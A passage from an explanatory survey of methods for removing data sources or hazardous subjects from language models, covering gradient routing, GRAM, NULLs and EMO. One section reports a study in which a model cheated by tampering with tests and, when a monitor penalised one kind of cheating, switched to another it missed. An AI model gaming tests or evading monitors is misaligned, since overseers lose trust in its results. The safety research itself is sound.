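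Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned about forests from the labelled stories, they also help to predict unlabelled forest stories. This leaves little error for the other weights to learn from, so those weights learn less about forests. In DEMix, an unlabelled forest story goes to the general expert and the forest expert isn't used, so the general expert has to learn about forests.

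Their larger test separated the knowledge less cleanly. In a model with 700 million weights, they routed 20 tokens such as "virus" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.94 on general web text, more than the 1.69 increase on virology text. After a little repair training on general text and an attempt to restore the virology knowledge with two documents, the loss was still 0.03 above its original level on general text and 0.18 above it on virology text. The deleted neurons had held virology knowledge, but also much that the model needed for other text.

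### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) introduced Selective Gradient Masking, a version of gradient routing that does less damage. In the main test, it reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feedforward neurons in each layer for the subject to be removed. Labelled text on that subject updates only the reserved weights. For a small share of the other text, the model runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining text trains the whole model normally.

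They trained a model of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7 percent of the tokens, and then removed the weights reserved for biology. At equal general ability, the model was worse at biology than one trained without the biology articles. It was also worse than one trained without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. Articles outside the biology category also contain some biology, and absorption probably drew part of it into the reserved weights. This method took 5 to 6 percent more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

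The removal was also hard to undo. The model needed 350 steps of further training on biology to reach an ordinary model's level, the same number as a model trained with the stricter of the two filters. A model given post-hoc unlearning needed only 50.

In a separate test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on one million Spanish tokens. The share of the Spanish that leaked into the other weights fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. This is encouraging, but all of these models are tiny.

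### A GRAM layer

Selective Gradient Masking reserves one removable block. GRAM has several, one for each labelled dataset. Each layer keeps a full-sized feedforward network, the core, which is active for all text. Beside it sit the modules, which are much smaller feedforward networks. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever are switched on:

h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in), with m₁ = 1

E₁ is the core, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and each switch mᵢ is 1 or 0. Roland and colleagues originally called the design a gradient-routed mixture of experts, but it has no learned router. The dataset's label sets the switches during training, and the operator sets them afterwards.

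In the model of 800 million weights that they used for their main test, token vectors have 1,600 numbers, the core has 6,400 neurons per layer, and each module has 640. Over 24 layers, a module therefore has

2 × 1,600 × 640 × 24 ≈ 49.2 million weights

Three settings control the training.

| Setting | What it controls | Children's stories | 800M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary factor | How often a labelled dataset comes up, relative to its size | 1 | 3 (4 for code) |
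| Auxiliary spread | Chance that a labelled batch also updates the shared weights | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Core robustness | Chance that a general batch also runs through one random module and updates it | 0.5 | 0.2 |

When the 800M model trains on a batch of virology papers, the label switches on the core and the virology module in every layer and leaves the modules for cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code off. In each layer, tokens pass through the shared attention, then through both the core and the virology module, and the layer adds their outputs. After computing the gradients, the training program always updates the virology module. It chooses at random whether to update the shared weights (the embeddings, attention layers and core) or freeze them for this batch. The other three modules don't change because they were off.

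Every batch of general web text runs through the core and updates the shared weights. In a fifth of these batches, one of the four modules, chosen at random, also runs and is updated. This trains the core to work both with and without modules.

The virology module therefore runs on one general batch in twenty, so it processes about 800 million of the 16 billion general tokens. It also processes about 120 million virology tokens, because the 40 million tokens of virology text are sampled at three times the normal rate. A module's training isn't limited to its subject, but no other module learns from that subject's labelled text.

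### Reading the compute ratio

Loss falls ever more slowly as training goes on, so the same difference in loss can correspond to very different amounts of training. Roland and colleagues therefore convert losses into training steps. For each dataset, they fit a curve to the loss of an ordinary model after s steps,

L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^−α

and use it in reverse to find the step at which the ordinary model reached a given loss. The compute ratio is

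L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the ordinary model)

Suppose an ordinary model's virology loss is 2.63 at step 12,000 and 2.50 when training ends at step 20,000. A model with a virology loss of 2.63 when its virology module is off then has a compute ratio of 12,000 / 20,000 = 0.6. These numbers are invented, but they fit a loss curve with a plausible exponent of 0.1, so a ratio of 0.6 may correspond to a loss only about 5 percent higher than the ordinary model's final loss.

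### The children's stories

The first test used the small model and the children's stories on which DEMix had done so badly. The four separate topics had modules, and the rest of the stories formed the general data. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five filtered models from scratch, one on the general data alone and four on the general data plus one topic each.

The table gives compute ratios averaged over the five configurations. The last column shows the ratios for the removed topics after an attacker has finetuned the model on 128 passages from each topic. Lower numbers are better in the last two columns.

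| Method | General topics | Retained topic | Removed topics | Removed, after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full copies of a filtered base | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt (post-hoc unlearning) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM scores within two points of filtering in every column and takes one training run, where filtering takes five. The removed topics still score 0.77 because most of what helps to predict a children's story is unrelated to its topic. In one sample, a boy hears a whirring noise outside his house. He finds a small glowing alien when the alien module is on, and tiny robots working in the fields when it is off.

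Adapters seem to remove more than GRAM does, probably only because the adapter model is somewhat weaker overall. Its general score is also lower, and the ratio of removed score to general score is nearly the same for all three methods, at 0.82 for GRAM, 0.81 for filtering and 0.82 for adapters.

On the same stories, with core robustness at zero, the general score was 0.98 with all modules off but only 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never trained on general text. With core robustness at one, the core came to depend on having a module beside it, and the general score with all modules off fell to 0.79. Values in the middle gave about 0.93 whether all modules were off or one was on.

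Roland and colleagues also raised the number of separate topics from 4 to 20, dividing the same amount of labelled text among them. The general score stayed at about 0.88 and the retained score at about 0.9, but removal became slightly less complete.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The 800M model trained on 16 billion tokens of educational web text, code and general scientific papers. Each of the four labelled datasets had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. Three held papers on virology, computer security and nuclear physics, and the fourth held programs in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stands in for a company's private code. The core data included general papers from the same archive, so that any loss measured after removing a module would reflect knowledge of the subject rather than familiarity with the layout of papers.

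GRAM again roughly matched the filtered models on general text and on the removed subjects. It did slightly better on the retained subjects, possibly because it had trained on all four subjects and learning one helps with the others. With the virology module on, its virology score was about 0.98. Each active module added 10 percent more weights to the feedforward layers, so Roland and colleagues shortened training to keep total compute equal to that of one ordinary model, whereas training five filtered models took five times as much.

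Switching off the virology module mostly affected virology. In a sentence about latent herpes infection, the model got much worse at predicting words such as "latency" and "viral" and hardly any worse at predicting ordinary words. An operator can also turn a module down by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As that number changes, the score on the module's subject changes smoothly, while the general score stays flat.

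To test whether the knowledge was really gone, Roland and colleagues finetuned each model on half a million tokens from the removed subject, about 1.3 percent of that subject's training text. They made up to 200 passes over this text and recorded the best result. GRAM and filtering resisted relearning about equally well. MaxEnt trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text, and finetuning brought that model most of the way back to the ordinary model's level.

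That attacker had a small budget. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more text or compute to partly recover the missing knowledge, even from a filtered model. Training can also make recovery harder than filtering alone does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data of a one-billion-weight model and also trained the model to get worse at medical text as training went on. Restoring its medical knowledge then took more than 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone. GRAM matches filtering, so it may resist recovery much less than DETER does, although nobody has compared the two directly.

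### Adapters on a filtered base

GRAM's closest rival is a much more familiar technique, low-rank adapters, which FlexMoRE also uses. Roland and colleagues trained an ordinary model on the general data alone, froze it, and then trained an adapter for each subject on a mix of that subject's text and general text. Each adapter had as many weights as a GRAM module, and the total compute was the same.

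In the 800M test, the adapters did about as well as GRAM on every measure, including recovery by finetuning. They also performed similarly to GRAM as models grew. Developers already know how to train and serve adapters, so on these results, a team that wanted four switchable subjects and had clean labels would have little reason to choose GRAM. Roland and colleagues point out that the test suited adapters, because each subject had little text and the model trained on it only briefly. With longer finetuning, adapters may run out of capacity.

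The type of module seems to matter less than when it is trained. In models with 100 million weights, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as adapters, and in a separate run they replaced the finetuned adapters with small feedforward networks. The results depended on the training method and hardly changed with the type of module.

GRAM did better in two situations, one of which was combining subjects. With all four modules on, its virology score was the same as with only the virology module on, even though the model had never trained with more than one module active. When four adapters ran together, performance fell in every category. A single training run with four GRAM modules therefore gives 16 usable combinations, which would take 16 runs with filtering.

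The other was missing labels.

### Training with half the labels

Real training sets aren't neatly sorted by subject. To imitate this, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the text and trained models with 400 million weights. The filtered model and the base for the adapters treated unlabelled text as general text, so they learned from any virology in it. GRAM switched on the core and all four modules for unlabelled text and updated all of them.

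| Method, with half the labels | General text | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Adapters on a filtered base | – | 0.85 |

Half of the virology papers brought the filtered model most of the way to an ordinary model's level. GRAM trained on the same papers but lost far more virology ability when its modules were off. Roland and colleagues attribute this to absorption: the labelled papers had already made the virology module good at virology, so the unlabelled ones mostly trained that module further rather than the core. The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly.

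This is probably GRAM's most useful property, but the comparison somewhat overstates its advantage. Roland and colleagues removed the labels at random. In practice, a classifier would miss the unusual documents, such as a chemistry paper with one dangerous paragraph, and these may be too unlike the labelled text for a module to absorb them. A developer with half the labels would also normally train a classifier on them to label the rest before filtering. GRAM also needed changes to perform well in this test, with modules only an eighth of their usual relative width.

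### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

In the largest experiment, Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with about 20 tokens of general text per weight. At each size, they trained an ordinary model, a GRAM model, a set of adapters and one filtered model, whose training data included virology but not the other three subjects. GRAM and the adapters stayed close to the filtered model at every size.

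For all three methods, the ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on nuclear physics mainly by learning general English, which any text can teach it. A large model has already learned general English, so more of its improvement has to come from physics papers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Rathi and Radford that found the same trend. In models of up to 1.8 billion weights, filtering hurt performance on the removed subject more as the models grew.

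The trend is relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, a bigger model with the module off is still better at the removed subject than a smaller one. Safety depends on this absolute level, because an attacker can use whatever ability the model still has.

Larger models also resisted finetuning better, but some of that improvement must come from the attacker's budget staying at half a million tokens while the datasets grew. The budget was about a fifth of a subject's training text for the smallest model and about 0.2 percent for the largest.

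Each method had only one run at 2 billion weights and one at 5 billion, so chance could have affected those results. The 5-billion GRAM model also did suspiciously well on virology with its module on. Roland and colleagues traced this to a change in how the training program adds up gradients. At smaller sizes, general text had diluted the modules' updates, so the researchers had sampled the labelled text three or four times as often to compensate. For the largest model, they fixed the dilution but kept the extra sampling. In a check at 200 million weights with normal sampling, the fix alone raised the retained score from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the removed score at about 0.7. The separation therefore looks sound, and the smaller GRAM models may have been slightly underrated.

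### Why GRAM suits restricting a subject better than deleting a source

A safety team that switches off virology wants a model that is bad at virology and hard to retrain on it. If the model behaves like one that never trained on the subject, it doesn't matter to the team whether virology papers changed a few of the shared weights during training. A publisher withdrawing its archive may care whether its text changed those weights, even if the model behaves as if it had never trained on the archive.

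In GRAM's main experiments, some of the training on dual-use text also updated the shared weights. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes these weights as frozen during such training, which would be an auxiliary spread of zero, but the main experiments used 0.3 and 0.5. In the 800M model, virology text appeared three times as often as normal and half of its batches updated the core, so each paper would have updated the core 1.5 times on average. If the model read every paper exactly three times, only one in eight would never have updated it. Deleting the module doesn't undo these updates, so removal isn't strict.

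A developer could set the spread to zero. These are the compute ratios at the two extremes, measured on the children's stories:

| Auxiliary spread | General | Retained | Removed | Removed, after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

At zero, no labelled story updates the core, and deleting a module meets the definition of strict removal, but the model is noticeably weaker even with the modules on. Removal still wouldn't be exact, because the core trains on some general text with a module running beside it and adjusts to what that module contributes. FlexOlmo's tuned router has a similar flaw, but it affects only about a million routing weights, while in GRAM it affects the whole shared model.

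The adapters don't have this problem. Their base never trains on the labelled text and stays frozen while they are trained, so deleting an adapter achieves strict removal with no extra work. A filtered base with adapters is the better of the two designs for an owner who may want to withdraw, as long as the developer knows which text to keep out of the base.

Module size is another obstacle to using GRAM for data sources. If each module is 10 percent of the core's width, ten modules would double the feedforward weights, and a model with a module for each of a thousand publishers would consist almost entirely of modules. The modules could be much smaller, as in the half-labelled test, but nobody has tried the method with hundreds of owners. Roland and colleagues also did not check whether a model with a module turned off could still recite passages from the removed text.

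Absorption might still help with copies. Some of what the model learns from syndicated articles that a publisher never labelled could end up in that publisher's module, whereas FlexOlmo would leave it in the public model. But the evidence so far concerns broad subjects, and a single newspaper's articles may not be distinctive enough for this to work.

### Open problems

Some knowledge may be impossible to separate. A model that understands cell biology well enough to help with vaccines already has much of the background needed to understand virology papers. Roland and colleagues accept that no method of restricting capabilities can cleanly divide subjects that overlap this much. Filtering would fail in the same way. Their tests might not reveal this failure, because they measure how well the model predicts text, not whether it can carry out a task.

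A developer also has to commit to the modules before pretraining begins. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes adding removable experts to an MoE that has already been pretrained. With only the masking rule from Selective Gradient Masking, the model still scored 68.4 percent on a test of hazardous biology after the new experts were removed. The rule stops new text from changing the original experts, but those experts had already learned the hazardous material.

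Nobody has yet post-trained a GRAM model. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning normally change the shared weights, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation. Training on instruction data that includes answers about viruses could give the core some of the knowledge meant for the module, unless those examples were labeled too.

Gradient routing itself can work at that stage. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used it against reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by cheating. The researchers gave an 8-billion-weight model number puzzles to solve in code, but the model could also pass by tampering with the test. An automatic monitor recognised only one way of cheating. When the researchers penalised the cases it caught, the model switched to another way of cheating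 in about 26 percent of its attempts.

They then froze the model and added two sets of new neurons, one to keep and one to throw away. Attempts that the monitor flagged could update only the disposable set. After they deleted that set, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved honestly was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Because the base model stayed frozen, the experiment doesn't show how GRAM's modules would fare if post-training changed the core.

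## NULLs: removing a single document's contribution

Every design so far gives each source or subject its own block of weights, so the model grows with each one. That works for eight datasets or four sensitive subjects, but not for Wikipedia if any of its roughly six million articles might need to be removed. Six million experts of FlexOlmo's size would have about 26 quadrillion weights, and six million copies of even the smallest FlexMoRE adapter would have nearly 9 trillion. Each expert would also have to learn from a single article, averaging about 760 tokens.

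In June 2026, Ghosal and colleagues published NULLs (natively unlearnable language models), which avoid this growth by giving each article its own combination of neurons from a shared pool. The number of possible combinations is practically unlimited.

### A combination of neurons for each article

A neuron is one of the values that a feedforward network computes between its matrix multiplications. In the main test, each layer has 500 backbone neurons, which are always on, and a pool of 8,000. The article's title serves as the seed for a pseudo-random number generator, which picks 100 pool neurons. The same title always gives the same 100. If h is the list of all 8,500 values, the layer's output is

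output = W · (m ⊙ h)

The mask m has a 1 for each of the 600 neurons in use and a 0 for the rest, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and W is the network's last matrix. There are about 10²³² ways to choose 100 neurons from 8,000, so two articles will practically never get the same mask. The generator can recreate the masks from the titles, so nobody has to store them.

Training is otherwise ordinary. Each article runs through the backbone and its own 100 pool neurons, and training updates both, along with the attention layers and embeddings. When a training sequence contains several articles, the model blocks attention between them so that information from one doesn't leak into another's neurons.

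To remove an article, the operator stops using its mask, which takes no training. The operator can also zero the weights of its 100 neurons, which is permanent but affects other articles too.

### Why an article's own facts settle in the pool

Facts specific to one article become separated from the rest because of the way networks forget, even though nothing in the training marks them. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) had already developed this idea for passages that occur many times in the training data.

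When only one article contains a fact, each pass over that article strengthens the fact in both the backbone and the article's pool neurons. The model then trains on millions of other articles before returning to this one. All of them change the backbone, which weakens the fact there, but only one in 80 uses any given pool neuron. When the article comes up again, its pool neurons still predict the fact fairly well, which leaves little error for the backbone to learn from. A fact found in many articles ends up in the backbone instead, because those articles use different pool neurons but all train the backbone.

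*Memorization Sinks* includes a proof for a much simplified network. Roughly, the strength with which a group of neurons favours the right next word at the end of training is

strength ≈ γ · [k(1 − c) − p(N − k) · ε · c]

N is the number of training steps, and k is how many of them use the repeated text. The step size is γ, ε measures how similarly other texts activate the neurons, and c is the probability the model gives to a typical word. The important term is p, the share of other texts for which the neurons are on. It is 1 for the backbone and 0.0125 for a pool neuron in NULLs. (The proof gives an upper limit for the backbone and a lower limit for the pool, with slightly different values of c.)

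As an example with invented numbers, suppose each visit adds 1 unit of strength and each other text removes 0.02 from the neurons it uses. With 39 other texts between visits, the backbone loses 0.78 and a pool neuron loses about 0.01.

In the 2025 experiments, the separation was incomplete. One experiment trained a model of 344 million weights on 100 children's stories, repeated 128 times each, mixed with 20,000 others. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. The new model's loss on them, after the pool was deleted, was about two-thirds that of a model that had not memorised them. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained mostly on web text, deleting the pool closed at least half of the gap between repeated and unfamiliar stories.

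The researchers first tried a rigid form of gradient routing, in which repeated stories could update only the memorisation neurons and all other text only the general ones. Even before any deletion, this model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model did. Deleting the memorisation neurons worsened its predictions further, because the general neurons had adapted to their presence. Pool neurons are off for most texts, so the rest of the network has less chance to depend on them.

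Memorization Sinks switched off the whole pool. NULLs ties each mask to a named source, so the operator can withhold one source and keep the others.

### Removing one Wikipedia article

For the main test, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model of one billion weights on Wikipedia, going through it seven times for a total of about 32 billion tokens. They used GPT-5 to turn sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions, each with a correct answer and several plausible wrong ones. The score is the truth ratio:

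truth ratio = P(correct)^(1/length) / average of P(wrong)^(1/length)

The exponents adjust for answers of different lengths. If the ratio is above 1, the model gives the right answer a higher adjusted probability, and the researchers count the fact as known.

The facts were sorted by whether other articles also contained them and whether a model retrained without the article could still get them right. The examples here come from an imaginary article about a minor engineer born in Lyon.

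| Kind of fact | Example | Mask withheld | Retrained without the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | The name of his first employer | Lost | Lost |
| Inferred | He spoke French | Kept | Kept |
| Shared | Lyon is on the Rhône | Kept | Kept |

The retrained model's answers determine whether a fact counts as unique or inferred, so its results for those two groups are true by definition. Withholding the mask gives nearly the same pattern without retraining.

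When an article's mask is withheld, the model instead uses the mask of the most similar remaining article, perhaps one about another engineer from Lyon, and some of the inferred facts may come from that article.

### The comparison with gradient-based unlearning

Ghosal and colleagues also tried to remove articles with two post-hoc methods. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, changing the weights to make the article's text less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does this more gently, putting less weight on an example as the model becomes less likely to produce it (Xu, Du and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, 2026).

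The target article was about an engineer. Over up to five passes on it, both methods reduced the model's knowledge of similar articles, such as those about his colleagues, roughly as fast as its knowledge of the target article.

A better-tuned baseline might have done less damage. Xu and colleagues report that NPO can forget more and preserve more when it also trains on text the model should keep, if the two goals are balanced well. This extra training requires suitable text and some tuning for each request, while NULLs requires neither.

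Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, examined why post-hoc methods are so easy to undo. They trained invented people's personal details into preselected weights of existing models, then checked whether unlearning methods changed those weights, using a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In a one-billion-weight model, SimNPO, a newer relative of NPO, largely stopped the model from giving out email addresses but scored only 0.515. A simple method that was given the location of those weights scored 0.915, and its model leaked the fewest addresses after further training. For phone and driver's licence numbers, the two methods withstood further training equally well. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who use sensitive data may do better to confine memorisation to known weights from the start, as NULLs is designed to do.

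### Removing Harry Potter

The other test removed a large body of related text. Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with one billion weights on 3.8 billion tokens of web text and the seven Harry Potter books. They grouped the web text into 5,000 clusters by subject, gave each cluster a mask, and gave the books one separate mask. They also trained a second model on the web text alone.

Without the books' mask, the first model matched the second at predicting the books' text and answering 200 questions about them. Given the opening words of the first book, it continued with a passage about a city council meeting. With the mask on, it produced garbled prose about Hogwarts and Madame Maxime.

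The researchers then searched by computer for short prompts that would make the model reproduce the books, and found it no easier to exploit than the model that had never trained on them. They also finetuned both models on some passages and measured how well they predicted others. Both improved at nearly the same rate, whereas an ordinary model that had unlearned the books with NPO recovered within ten training steps.

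These attacks all start with the mask off. Someone with a copy of the weights and the mask generator could enter the source's name and switch the mask back on, which would be much easier than finetuning. A developer who releases the weights therefore gets little protection from withholding a mask unless they also zero the neurons.

### General ability

NULLs did about as well as an ordinary transformer with the same number of weights. They averaged 56.0 percent on four tests of science knowledge and common sense, compared with 55.5 percent for the transformer, and recalled facts from individual Wikipedia articles about equally well.

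The benchmark result is reassuring, but the test was not very demanding. On Winogrande, which offers two choices per question, NULLs scored 53.0 and the ordinary model 51.0, so both were close to guessing. Any loss of ability in reasoning or programming might appear only in models that can do those things well.

### How quickly permanent deletion uses up the pool

Each article uses 100 of the 8,000 pool neurons in a layer, so two articles share an average of 100 × 100/8,000 = 1.25 pool neurons per layer, and about 28 percent of pairs share none. This small overlap is why withholding one article's mask hardly affects another article.

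But each neuron serves 6,000,000/80 = 75,000 articles. Zeroing one article's neurons takes at least one neuron from about 72 percent of all the others. After n such deletions, the expected share of the pool that has gone is

1 − (1 − 1/80)ⁿ

| Articles permanently deleted | Pool neurons zeroed, of 8,000 | Neurons lost by a typical remaining article, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 946 | 12 |
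| 55 | 3,995 | 50 |
| 100 | 5,726 | 72 |
| 500 | 7,985 | nearly all |

Permanently deleting 55 articles, fewer than one in 100,000, would blank about half of the pool. The backbone would keep its general knowledge, but the model would lose much of what it had learned from individual articles across Wikipedia.

A larger pool helps only in proportion to its size. To delete one percent of Wikipedia and keep half the pool, each layer would need about 8.7 million pool neurons, more than a thousand times the current number. Giving each article more neurons in a proportionally larger pool wouldn't allow more deletions, because each one would still remove 1/80 of the pool, but it does improve memory. In trials on a quarter of Wikipedia, increasing the neurons per article from 50 to 250 at constant overlap raised the average truth ratio from about 1 to 5.8, with no consistent effect on what remained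 after withholding the mask.

A developer facing many requests would therefore have to rely on withholding masks, which would restrict access to the removed articles but leave them in the weights. This may be acceptable for a model that runs only on the developer's servers.

Deletion requests may also arrive in batches. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) point out that researchers usually test unlearning on random examples, though real people can coordinate their requests. In one of their examples, a guild of romance authors votes to withdraw all its members' novels. If every novel had its own mask, zeroing a few hundred of them would destroy nearly the whole pool. A single mask for the guild would require only one deletion, but then an author couldn't withdraw individually.

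Ghosal and colleagues suggest assigning masks by publisher or author for copyright, and by document for privacy. They leave open how to handle a removal request that matches no existing mask.

### Removal that is measured, not strict

Every article updates the backbone, the attention layers and the embeddings, so withholding an article's mask or zeroing its neurons does not strictly remove its contribution. The evidence for NULLs comes from behavioural tests, which can miss leaks. In the smaller Wikipedia trials, more overlap between masks let slightly more article-specific knowledge into the shared weights.

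Roland and colleagues make this point when comparing NULLs with their own method, GRAM, which limits how often sensitive text updates its core. They also note that Ghosal and colleagues tested NULLs on many individual facts at a single model size, rather than on a few broad subjects. The two papers appeared within weeks of each other, and neither method has been run on the other's task, so it isn't clear how much GRAM's restriction would help with single documents.

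The mechanism may also depend on repetition. The Wikipedia model was trained on each article seven times, so the pool neurons could take over from the backbone across repeated exposures. A large model may train on a web page only once. Facts from that page should still fade faster in the backbone, but the experiments don't show how cleanly they would separate. The problem would be smaller for a publisher with thousands of articles under one mask, because that mask would be used often.

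Copies are a problem here too. If ten sites carry the same report under ten masks, the backbone will tend to learn it as shared knowledge, unless the developer finds the copies before training and gives them all one mask. Memorization Sinks still worked when mistakes in this matching gave a tenth of the repetitions the wrong label, but it worked much less well when half were wrong.

The model must also select the right mask for each prompt. NULLs keeps a vector summarising each source's text, compares the prompt with all of them, and switches on only the mask for the closest match, even when a question draws on two articles. In the Wikipedia test, the researchers supplied the correct mask themselves whenever they measured the model's knowledge, so those scores don't include errors in selecting a mask. A developer removing an article would also need to delete its summary vector, which was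 computed from the article.

Ghosal and colleagues haven't tested models much larger than one billion weights, or any that have been through post-training. Post-training could weaken the separation, as it might in GRAM, and they propose looking for a training penalty that would preserve the separation.

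## EMO: experts that group by topic without assigned data

Every design so far requires someone to label each text by source, subject or document before training. EMO, which researchers at UC Berkeley and Ai2 released in May 2026, gets experts to group by subject using only the boundaries between documents. Of all these designs, it is closest to how developers build the largest models. But it can't remove a source, and its developers haven't tested whether it can remove a subject.

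### Hundreds of small experts

Mixtral, released in late 2023, had eight experts per layer and used two for each token. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 128 experts for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi K2. The table shows three open-weight models from 2026. The model sizes come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, DeepSeek's V4 model card, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which also gives the expert counts for A.X K2. The other expert counts come from Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* and Lockwood's *deepseek v4 pro*.

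| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Experts to choose from | Chosen per token | Share chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 384 | 6 | 1.6% |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 256 | 8 | 3.1% |

Developers add experts because this improves a model with almost no extra computation. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models with up to 6.6 billion weights, holding the computation per token fixed at each size. Predictions kept improving as they added experts, even when the experts together had 128 times as many weights as a single token used.

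### What ordinary experts specialise in

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained an ordinary MoE as a baseline. To see what its experts had learned, they grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by the experts the router favoured. Many of the groups matched types of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. Ai2's announcement of the model, *EMO* (2026), uses a health article as an example. In the ordinary MoE, the article's largest group was possessives and definite articles, so the router treated the article much like any other text containing "the" or "your".

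DeepSeek-V4-Pro does some of this by design. According to Lockwood, its first three layers use hash routing, a fixed rule that picks experts based only on the token's identity. Every "the" therefore goes to the same experts in those layers, whatever the text is about.

But word type only partly explains what experts do. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) had a language model describe the text on which each of several hundred experts had most effect, then checked the descriptions on new examples. They found that experts often do one narrow job, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language of most mathematics papers. Such an expert works mainly on scientific text, but deleting it would probably damage the model's LaTeX formatting and leave its mathematical ability intact.

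*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the pattern to the router. Since the router only multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, tokens with similar vectors must get similar experts. The vector depends mostly on the word itself in early layers and more on the surrounding text in later ones. For "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a programming context, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used largely the same experts in its first layer and increasingly different ones in later layers.

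A November 2026 analysis of the neurons inside experts may explain why earlier studies disagreed. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored every neuron in six models by how much it contributed to text of a given kind, such as medicine, mathematics or code, and took the top 6.25 percent in each layer. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 percent of their top neurons, compared with 15 to 24 percent for samples of different kinds.

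So these models do separate subjects, but not along the boundaries between experts. For a typical subject, 13 to 23 percent of the experts held 66 to 83 percent of the neurons that were important only for that subject, but those experts also held neurons for other subjects. This fits the earlier pruning result, in which a model kept much of its science ability without its science experts.

### One pool for each document

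EMO changes the routing rule during training. Tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject, so EMO makes them all choose from one pool of experts. The router picks the pool by averaging its own preferences over the document. If pₜ(i) is the probability that the router gives expert i for token t, and the document has T tokens, then

D = the d experts with the highest average (1/T) · Σₜ pₜ(i)

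Experts outside the pool D get a probability of zero, and the others are rescaled to add up to 1:

p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σⱼ pₜ(j), summed over the experts j in D

Each token then goes to the k experts with the highest p̂. With 128 experts, a pool of 32 and 8 active per token, every token in a document goes to 8 of the same 32 experts. Another document may get a different pool.

This invented example has five experts, a pool of three and two active experts, and the whole document is "The patient recovered".

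| Expert | "The" | "patient" | "recovered" | Average | In the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | No |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 | No |

An ordinary MoE would send "The" to experts 4 and 5, which might handle articles in every kind of text. EMO sends it to experts 1 and 3, with weights of 0.50 and 0.38. The experts that process medical words therefore also learn the grammar around them, which they need to work without the rest of the model.

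Training with a fixed pool of 32 experts produced a model that worked best with about that many. In short trials, it scored 36.6 on MMLU with 32 experts and 33.6 with all of them. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore drew a new pool size at random for each document, from 8 experts to the full set. The scores then rose steadily with the number of experts, reaching 38.1 with all of them.

### Balancing over many documents

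Ordinary load balancing works against the pools. A common form of the penalty is

penalty = n · Σᵢ fᵢ · Pᵢ

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of routing choices that went to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gave it. The penalty is 1 when all experts are used equally.

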